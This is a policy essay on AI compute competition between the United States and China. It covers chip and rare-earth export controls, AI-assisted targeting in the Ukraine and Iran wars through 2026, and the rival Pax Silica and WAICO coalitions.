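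The controls on memory and lithography, which required cooperation from South Korea and the Netherlands, seem to have restricted China more than the controls on finished American chips. Buyers can smuggle finished chips in a suitcase or rent them over the internet. Controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are harder to evade because each machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. The most effective part of the American policy therefore depended on allied companies. Their governments joined partly under pressure, which worked because the companies' factories needed American technology.

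### Rare earths

China also controls a chokepoint, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a trade war over Trump's tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop work within weeks.

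Washington responded with controls on other goods, including the jet engines for the C919, and then made concessions. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip that it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by SemiAnalysis, said the sales were necessary to restart Chinese shipments of key materials. In October Beijing announced much broader controls. They copied the American foreign direct product rule by covering goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

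It's harder to tell whether rare earths also explain the H200 decision. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months, and the tariff was expected to raise revenue. China also refused most of the chips, which suggests they weren't what it most wanted from the truce. But the fear of Chinese retaliation affected enforcement. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reported.

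China can also restrict exports to American allies. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Rare earths are probably a less durable chokepoint than advanced chipmaking machines, because other countries have the ores and know how to refine them, whereas nobody has copied ASML's best machines. But new refineries and magnet factories will take years to build, and until then the United States can't tighten its controls without risking a rare earth shortage at home.

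### Is compute the binding constraint?

IAPS compares compute to oil in the Second World War, as a resource that is scarce, useful and concentrated enough to control. OpenAI has spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, which suggests that chips limit it more than staff do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites forecasts that a training run could use millions by 2030.

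The most persuasive testimony comes from people at Chinese AI companies, who have little reason to flatter American policy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese AI leaders also played down expectations of overtaking the United States because of the chip shortage. One of them, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

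The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling the H200 to China on the grounds that three million of them would have given it more compute in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That seems exaggerated, since on Epoch AI's figures a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei's 2026 output to half of Nvidia's.

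The main counterargument is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution warned in 2025 that China would eventually have both efficient algorithms and advanced chips of its own. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips instead of buying more. This refutes the idea that scarcity is good for Chinese AI overall, but not the narrower worry that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. Beijing was already subsidising a domestic chip industry in 2014 and would have pursued independence anyway, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to accept worse chips until Washington made the supply of better ones unreliable.

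A shortage of good chips is the main constraint in China, which has plenty of electricity, while American companies can buy the chips but often wait years for a grid connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses a financial model to compare the value of the same data centre in different countries, accounting for construction costs, taxes, electricity prices, revenue and the time it takes to start operating.

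Speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay. Chips make up most of the cost and are about equally expensive everywhere, so countries compete mainly on how soon the chips can start earning money. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest, and Germany ranked last. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

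Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition should combine its members' land, power, money and factories. In this plan, allies matter mainly as a source of material resources. The model supports part of their conclusion by showing how quickly the American advantage could shrink if permits and grid connections slowed down. But it calculates where a company would profit most, so it can't show whether the countries that host data centres will gain any say over how others use AI. It also ranks the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, among the two best places to build, though a war in the Middle East that delayed projects there by a year and a half would drop it to fourth.

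## The wars in Ukraine and Iran, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. In both wars the stronger side expected to finish within weeks, and neither war had ended by early December 2026. Armies in both wars used AI to find and attack targets, so these wars are the best available evidence of what AI adds to a material lead in combat.

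### Russia's advantage in 2022

Russia had a large lead in every resource that analysts usually count. These are rounded figures from just before the invasion.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 145 million | 41 million | 3.5 to 1 |
| GDP | $1,840 billion | $200 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Active troops | 900,000 | 197,000 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Annual military spending | $66 billion | $6 billion | 11 to 1 |

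Russia's advantage over Ukraine was about 8 to 1 by Arreguín-Toft's formula for population and troops, and about 24 to 1 by Beckley's measure of net resources. Some American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops at first and spread them over several fronts. Its commanders had planned for little resistance, and columns north of Kyiv ran short of fuel. By early April 2022 Russia had withdrawn from the whole area around the capital. Western countries had trained Ukrainian soldiers since 2014 and rushed in shoulder-fired missiles, but Ukraine fought the battle for Kyiv mostly with its own Soviet-era artillery.

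The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021 even though its army was larger than the Taliban's. When Russia invaded Ukraine six months later, Ukraine's president stayed in Kyiv and tens of thousands of people volunteered to fight. The two governments differed in many other ways, but Ukrainians' belief that their state was worth defending probably explains its initial survival better than foreign weapons do.

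### How much Ukraine depended on allies

Ukraine has needed foreign aid as well as volunteers to sustain a long war. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre that tracks this aid, counted about €267 billion in allocations from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024.

| Donor | Military | Financial and humanitarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | €62 billion | €70 billion | €132 billion |
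| United States | €64 billion | €50 billion | €114 billion |
| Others | €4 billion | €17 billion | €21 billion |

The Trump administration ended almost all new American donations in 2025. European governments gave more, partly by buying American weapons for Ukraine, and in December 2025 the EU agreed to lend another €90 billion over two years.

One way to estimate Ukraine's dependence is to look at a single year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Ukraine's own military spending in 2023 at $65 billion, which was 59 percent of Russia's $109 billion. Military aid added at least $35 billion and brought the total to 91 percent. Foreign governments and lenders also provided about $42 billion for pensions, salaries and other civilian costs, which let Kyiv spend its taxes on the war. If Ukraine had needed to take that $42 billion out of its defence budget, it would have had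 only $23 billion left, or about a fifth of what Russia spent. Allies therefore paid for somewhere between a third and three-quarters of Ukraine's war effort that year. (Russia's money also went further, because shells and soldiers cost less there.)

An interruption in American aid gives some idea of how much the aid mattered. Congress took six months to approve an aid request made in October 2023, and in April 2024 the American commander in Europe testified that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one. Ukraine lost the town of Avdiivka in that period, but its front didn't collapse then or in 2025, when Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. By 2025 Europe was funding Ukraine, which was building millions of drones a year. Ukraine could probably have held Kyiv in 2022 without much foreign equipment, but it's hard to see how it could have fought for almost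 five years without foreign money.

Russia had partners too. Iran supplied drones, North Korea sent shells and more than 10,000 soldiers, and China sold electronic parts. In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion, but India and China abstained and went on to buy much of Russia's oil. Although the vote fairly reflected how illegitimate most governments considered the invasion, it did not reliably predict what they would give up to oppose it. Estonia and Lithuania, which border Russia, gave Ukraine some of the most aid as a share of GDP, so fear explains part of the support for Ukraine.

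### Drones and targeting software

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive. The pilot watches the view from its camera through goggles and flies it into a vehicle or trench. Its weakness is the radio link. Jamming is strongest near the target, so the pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres.

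AI helps with this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks that part of the image and steers without a signal. In 2025 the researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half.

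Other software finds targets. Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video, satellite pictures and reports from soldiers on a shared map, and image recognition picks out vehicles and guns that a tired analyst might miss. An officer then chooses what to attack and which weapon to use.

Neither side has kept such an advantage for long. Russia first fired Iranian Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022 and began building its own the next year. By mid-2025 it was launching more than 5,000 a month. Ukraine answered the Shaheds with cheap interceptor drones and long-range drones of its own. On one day in October 2026, Moscow said it had destroyed more than 800 Ukrainian drones heading for Russian cities (Gatopoulos and Blann, *Ukraine and Russia eye new peace talks*, 2026). In 2024 Russia also began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, so they can't be jammed, and within about a year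 Ukraine was making them in quantity. Both countries build their drones largely from Chinese parts, so neither could rely on a lead in components.

Two US Air Force officers conclude in The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war* that industrial capacity, logistics and willingness to accept losses will still decide wars between major powers. They point out that both armies in Ukraine use AI heavily and neither has gained a decisive advantage. This is good evidence about wars between opponents with similar technology, but much weaker evidence about wars in which only one side has it. Drones have also helped Ukraine more than Russia, because they make any movement within 10 or 20 kilometres of the front very dangerous. This hurts the attacking army, which has been Russia's for most of the war.

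### The front and the negotiations in late 2026

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine. The front barely moved between May and November 2026, according to *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026). A Ukrainian operation that began in late May stopped Russia from encircling the line of fortified cities in Donetsk. In September and October, Russia lost more ground than it gained overall, making net gains only in the Sumy and Zaporizhzhia regions.

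Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, for the first time since February. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange and nothing else of importance. Russia still demands that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of the Donbas that Russian forces haven't managed to take. President Zelensky has said Ukraine would stop fighting along the current front without recognising Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). But Ukraine wants guarantees against another invasion, and Russia rejects the European troops who might provide them.

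In the talks, Russia is asking Ukraine to give up by treaty the rest of the Donbas, which the Russian army couldn't capture. Ukraine is no closer to its larger aim of recovering all its territory.

### The American and Israeli campaign against Iran

The gap in resources was much wider in the Iran war. The American economy is at least 70 times the size of Iran's, and the American defence budget is more than 100 times as large.

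On 4 March, press secretary Karoline Leavitt listed four US war aims, which the White House collected in *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The United States would destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its armed partners from destabilising the region, and guarantee that it never obtained a nuclear weapon. President Trump had also urged Iranians to take over their government, but he left open what success in Tehran would look like once the bombing stopped, according to Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out ‘Clear’ Aims for Iran Strikes*.

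The opening attack on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. It suggests and ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each, and officers make the final decision. American newspapers reported that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, although Trump had ordered federal agencies the day before the attack to phase out the company's products. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Palantir's chief technology officer, whose company has an interest in the claim, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large operation in which AI played a central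 role.

A faster process still depends on correct information. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. According to press accounts, an early military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated data about the site. Nobody has established publicly whether AI contributed. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding as "unserious nonsense".

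The campaign went well by its own military measures. In March Leavitt said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 percent and that American forces had destroyed more than 140 naval vessels, Asianet Newsable reported. After a ceasefire in April, General Dan Caine, the senior American officer, said his forces had achieved their three objectives in 38 days, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). The objectives covered Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry. They did not include the nuclear programme or Iran's partners, the two aims hardest to achieve from the air.

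Trump also lowered his claims about Iran's missiles. In late March he said 90 percent of its missiles and launchers were gone, but by mid-May he said 82 percent of the missiles had been destroyed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran war enters sixth month as Donald Trump's goals keep shifting*. If the later figure is right, Iran still had 18 percent of its missiles, nearly twice the 10 percent implied by the earlier one.

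### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran couldn't defeat the American air force, so it attacked easier targets. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that hosted them, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Reopening the strait later became one of Washington's main goals.

Destroying most of a country's navy isn't enough to make a strait safe if that country can still attack ships with drones. The United States has to stop nearly all of Iran's drones, because even a few hits can deter shipping. If Iran attacks 20 ships a week and American forces stop 95 percent of the attacks, one ship a week is still hit, and many owners and insurers won't accept that risk. The actual rate was higher. A naval information centre counted 17 tankers struck in the strait between 1 and 29 November, and the New York Times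 reported that at least 15 ships had been hit in the second half of the month while under American protection.

Negotiations produced one serious agreement, a memorandum the two governments signed in June. Under it, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, while Washington waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called this a major American concession. The memorandum left most details of the nuclear programme to later talks. By 1 July the negotiators were again discussing shipping, which they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, and Iran was planning to charge tolls from mid-August, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

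The ceasefire broke down a week later, and Iran closed the strait again. The United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports, which costs the US Navy about $32.5 million a day. In early August Trump cancelled "massive strikes" he had authorised, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026), and the administration turned to economic pressure. The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026) reported that in September Iran was still demanding American concessions before it would reopen the strait. The two countries had not reached a settlement by early December.

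The war had cost the United States $48.3 billion by 13 November, only about a twentieth of a year's defence budget. That excludes damage to American bases, which Xinhua's *Iran war bill reaches 48.3 bln USD* (2026) puts at $5 billion to $15 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American deaths by late October. But the closure of the strait raised fuel prices for every American driver. The war and its economic effects contributed to severe Republican losses in the November elections, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026), and Democrats will control Congress from January.

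Automated armies are supposed to spare a strong state the political damage at home that Mack described. Few American soldiers died in this war, but higher petrol prices caused political damage instead.

### Data centres as targets

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes damaged two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates, more than many customers had prepared for. Banks and payment services were among those that lost access.

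These centres were running ordinary services rather than a rival's AI project, but the attacks make the threat to such projects that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe more believable. A data centre is large, easy to find and impossible to move, and it needs outside power and cooling. A drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can put one out of action. A country that leads in compute must therefore defend its data centres. If its lead depends on centres in the Gulf, it must also keep peace with Iran or intercept nearly everything Iran launches.

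### Which allies helped

Israel carried out a large part of the bombing. The Gulf monarchies had wanted to stay out, but Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back after Iran attacked their territory. The UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks too, so Iran also lost support through its conduct.

European governments mostly avoided involvement in the war. Spain refused to let American forces use its bases for the attack. Britain at first refused too, then allowed missions against Iranian missile sites. When Trump asked for warships to help reopen the strait, most of the countries he named declined. By June he was openly questioning NATO's support, as Menon, Hilotin and colleagues reported in *Live updates*.

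If more allies had joined, the United States would have saved some money. Partners paid most of the American bill for the Gulf War, whereas in October 2026 Washington was still asking allies to share the cost of repairing its bases. A few more European frigates probably wouldn't have reopened the strait, since the much larger American navy couldn't protect the ships it was escorting. The refusals are evidence that governments doubted the war's legitimacy or feared its costs, but they are weaker evidence that those doubts determined the result.

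### Aims and results

The table compares the main aims in both wars with the position in early December 2026.

| Aim | Military result | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: control Ukraine's government | Failed at Kyiv in 2022 | Ukraine remains independent |
| Russia: take the Donbas | Holds most of it | Ukraine refuses to give up the rest |
| Ukraine: recover all its territory | Recovered some; Russia holds about a fifth | No Russian withdrawal agreed |
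| US: destroy Iran's missiles and navy | Largely achieved | Iran still attacks ships and neighbours |
| US: stop Iran's armed partners | Weakened some | The Houthis began new offensives in September |
| US: prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon | Buried much of the uranium | No working agreement on its removal |
| US: reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added later) | Partial escorts and a counter-blockade | Not achieved |

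The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is the clearest case of a military success that fell short of its aim. About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, probably lie under sites that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025. Removing the material would take either Iran's permission or a large and dangerous ground operation, according to ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026).

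### Whether more force would have worked

Supporters of the Iran war can reply that it shows the effects of American restraint, not the limits of material power. The United States sent no invasion force, spared most of Iran's power stations and cancelled its August strikes.

The United States was also running out of particular weapons. CSIS data indicate that American forces used about 65 percent of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors between February and July, and the shortage was reportedly one reason Trump called off the strikes. This partly supports the materialist view, because a bigger stockpile would have allowed a longer campaign. But it also shows that a huge economy helps little in the first months of a war, when an army has to fight with the weapons it already has. More bombing might have further reduced the attacks on shipping. An invasion would have meant a ground war in a country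 with about 90 million people and nearly four times the area of Iraq.

For Ukraine, the materialist reply is stronger. Once we count allied money, the two sides spent similar amounts in 2023, so we would expect roughly a stalemate based on resources. Many Ukrainians also think their partners sent tanks, long-range missiles and aircraft too late and in numbers too small to win. The United States gave about 0.15 percent of its GDP a year up to 2024, so it could have afforded more. It held back partly because Russia has nuclear weapons, which are also a material resource. Russia limited its own effort in 2022 by waiting seven months to call up reservists. A larger force at the start might have taken Kyiv.

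Ukraine's survival is evidence that allies matter, mostly because of the resources they supplied. But Ukraine had to be willing to use those resources, and its allies would have had little to support if Kyiv had surrendered in the first week.

Two unfinished wars can't show how often superior resources succeed, especially since long wars attract the most attention. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in one night without losing a soldier, and the remaining officials soon began cooperating with Washington. Anyone who studied only that operation would conclude that material superiority works very well.

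The Iran war counts against the stronger claim that a big enough lead, with AI to speed up targeting, will reliably achieve the political aim. Better AI might have helped, for example by finding drone launchers hidden along the coast before they fired, but it would have helped less with the uranium, since the Americans already had a good idea where it was.

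## Rival AI coalitions, 2025 to 2026

Most European governments stayed out of the war with Iran. But in June 2026, with that war still unresolved, the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined an American coalition on AI supply chains. Three weeks later 29 countries, most in Asia and Africa, founded a rival organisation in Shanghai. Countries can often get American chips or Chinese models without joining either group, so having many members may not give a group much influence.

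### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on China for the minerals, chips and infrastructure behind AI. The first seven countries to sign the declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Other counts vary slightly, partly because they treat the EU and Taiwan differently.

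Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits a country to very little. In the Lithuanian government's copy, which is about 500 words long, the members "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation on everything from refining minerals to building AI models. They set no deadlines, budget or penalties, and don't mention China. The United States also signs separate agreements with individual partners. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America calls this a hub-and-spoke model in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. It lets the United States use each partner's strengths, but it gives the partners no votes and little protection if American policy changes. Ikenberry would expect such a coalition to be less likely to outlast the American lead than one with binding rules.

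At a summit in Washington in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Some, such as Bahrain, signed it without joining Pax Silica. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and say they will explore exporting AI technology together, according to the text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, has called for "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and promised to resist "burdensome regulations" that reach across borders, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

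The statement is therefore also an attempt to win acceptance for the rule that governments should regulate AI lightly. There is little sign so far that it has changed any laws. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI Act in November 2025, but that was a month before Pax Silica began.

A smaller group of ten countries went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to treat protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared task, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Their definitions cover ports, power grids and data networks as well as chips and the know-how to make them.

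The declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits (*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week (*India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, Open Magazine), but a 3 December report still listed ten signatories.

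That report, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), also describes a proposed $250 million fund, a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions about where the money will come from. The fund would be less than half of what the Carnegie Endowment estimates a one-year delay would cost a single 100-megawatt American data centre. Bean thinks the Panama project could help enforce export controls by tracking chips and minerals in transit. But he found few tangible results after the June summit, and he wanted signed contracts and construction by the coalition's first anniversary in December.

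### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Nine more countries had joined by mid-August.

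Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on a treaty. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founders to ratify, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO plans to focus on building AI skills and capacity in poorer countries.

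Beijing's main argument for the organisation is "digital sovereignty". In a paper for a UN meeting in July, China wrote that all countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology, as Stanciuc reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The argument probably appeals to the 120 or so countries whose chip purchases the Biden administration planned to limit in 2025. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the Americans of building an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that American companies would lose markets if China were excluded.

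Open-weight models make the argument more believable because no foreign government can switch them off, though users still depend on Chinese companies for new versions. But China has weakened the argument by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory after a dispute with the Dutch and holding up Airbus deliveries to put pressure on Europe's aviation regulator. Chinese officials also use "digital sovereignty" to mean a government's right to control what its citizens see online, which protects governments more than their citizens.

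Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so WAICO's members get no special access to the most useful thing China offers. The United States can reserve chips for friendly countries, which gives it much more to bargain with when it recruits members.

### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. It hopes to get technology, factory jobs and a place in the supply chain from the Americans. A 2026 agreement involving Nvidia could also bring it up to $10 billion for a cluster of data centres, ABC News reported. Kazakhstan hopes that working with the Chinese side will let it help set AI standards, and it already receives Chinese direct investment, which reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two sums aren't comparable, because the Nvidia figure is a ceiling on future spending while the Chinese money arrived in a single year.

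Geography explains much of this caution. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and long borders with both Russia and China, and most of its oil exports cross Russia by pipeline. If it sided openly with Washington, either neighbour could do it a lot of harm, and American troops would be unlikely to come to its aid. But it mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium and has other minerals that both superpowers want. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that Kazakhstan's position was very precarious.

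In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote in it that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). Countries that committed themselves would share in investment opportunities, but would lose them if they also joined the Chinese organisation. Only Kazakhstan was in both coalitions at the time, so for the other signatories the letter was a warning against joining the Chinese organisation later.

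The State Department repeated the threat in October, saying that no country could be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" would let Kazakhstan keep its seat in Shanghai if it did little there. In late October it still belonged to both groups, with no sign that it had lost the Nvidia deal. Its hedging had worked for about three months, though WAICO had hardly begun and Kazakhstan had not yet had to vote or share data with either side.

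### Indonesia, India and the Netherlands

The table shows what each superpower offers four countries, and so what it could withdraw, and what each country could withhold in return.

| | American offer | Chinese offer | What the country could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips, investment | Investment, trade, a say in WAICO | Uranium, other minerals, cheap power |
| Indonesia | Chips, lower tariffs | Nickel refineries, cheap models | Nickel, a market of 280 million people |
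| India | Chips, data centres, customers for its software firms | Rare earth magnets, fertiliser, machinery | Engineers, a market of 1.4 billion people |
| Netherlands | Military protection, cloud services, parts for ASML | Customers for ASML, rare earths, simple chips | ASML's lithography machines |

Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, which goes into batteries and steel, but Chinese companies own about three-quarters of the country's nickel refining capacity. Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, though American officials plan to include it in the second phase of the Panama cargo project. Washington has used tariffs as well as offers. After threatening a 32 percent tariff, it settled in July 2025 for 19 percent and Indonesia's promise to lift limits on exporting critical minerals to the United States.

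Indonesia's telecoms company Indosat buys Nvidia chips, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai AI company was using about 2,300 of them in Jakarta. The American rule of November 2026 requires new licences for such chips. The rule may keep the chips from Chinese developers, but it also makes the United States a less dependable supplier to a country it hopes to recruit.

India was not in Pax Silica at its launch but joined in February 2026, weeks after the United States agreed to cut its 50 percent tariff on Indian goods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some Indians saw the coalition as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, which gave India a reason to join. A more basic motive is India's conflict with China. Their troops fought a deadly clash on the disputed border in 2020, and India banned TikTok soon afterwards. Walt's theory that states balance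 against threats therefore explains India's choice at least as well as the attraction of American technology does. However, India still belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia.

Dutch officials attended the launch of Pax Silica, but the Netherlands didn't sign until June. It has the strongest bargaining position of the four because nobody else makes machines like ASML's best ones. The Dutch worry about depending on the United States as well as on China. After Washington imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague in 2025, the court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft denied cutting off the court.

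European officials have presented joining the American coalition as a way to become more independent. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes joining as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", the same goal that leads officials to look for alternatives to American cloud companies. 凤凰网 reported that some EU members also feared the rules Washington proposed in November were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate technology. Europe is hedging by joining the coalition while reducing its dependence on the United States.

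### Who uses which models

Use of a country's AI is a better measure of its influence than signatures, because switching suppliers takes money and effort. American companies were well ahead among ordinary users in 2025, when OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. They also ran the most data centres that rent out computing power for AI. Oxford researchers counted 87 run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies, and found that most countries had none.

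Chinese companies did best among developers who build on open-weight models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found that Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at 16 percent. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of its traffic that year and approached 30 percent in some weeks. Both figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use, because download figures measure copies rather than users and OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare models.

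Countries don't always use AI models from the coalition they join. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, the American coalition, but a month before the coalition's launch, Singapore's national AI programme released a new version of its model for Southeast Asian languages, built on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google.

In January 2026 Microsoft published estimates of DeepSeek's share of AI use in each country. DeepSeek had 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. OpenAI and other American companies don't offer their services in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so people there had few alternatives. In Africa the most likely reason is that DeepSeek was free. As a competitor, Microsoft has an interest in drawing attention to DeepSeek, but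 it gives the same explanations, which don't flatter either side.

### Price, trust and legitimacy

A buyer's choice of an expensive model is better evidence of trust than its choice of a cheap one. Suppose a ministry could pay $100,000 a year for an American model or $10,000 for a Chinese one that does the job almost as well. If it picks the Chinese model, we learn only that its distrust of China isn't strong enough to make it pay $90,000 more a year. It may still have no respect for China's views on AI. If it picks the American model, it must value something besides price, such as quality, security or good relations with Washington.

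Users can also adopt a Chinese model without accepting its censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used the model because it was good and free, and DeepSeek's permissive licence left China no grounds to object.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The EU was the most trusted even though it has by far the least computing power of the three, which is some of the clearest evidence that legitimacy and material superiority differ. The survey is weaker evidence that legitimacy brings influence, since the same people mostly use American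 products.

Trust also varies a lot by country. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people which superpower their region should side with if it had to choose. In its 2025 survey, 52 percent chose the United States and 48 percent China. But 72 percent of the Indonesians chose China, while 86 percent of the Filipinos chose the United States. If the United States forced countries in the region to choose, it might well lose Indonesia even if it won over the Philippines.

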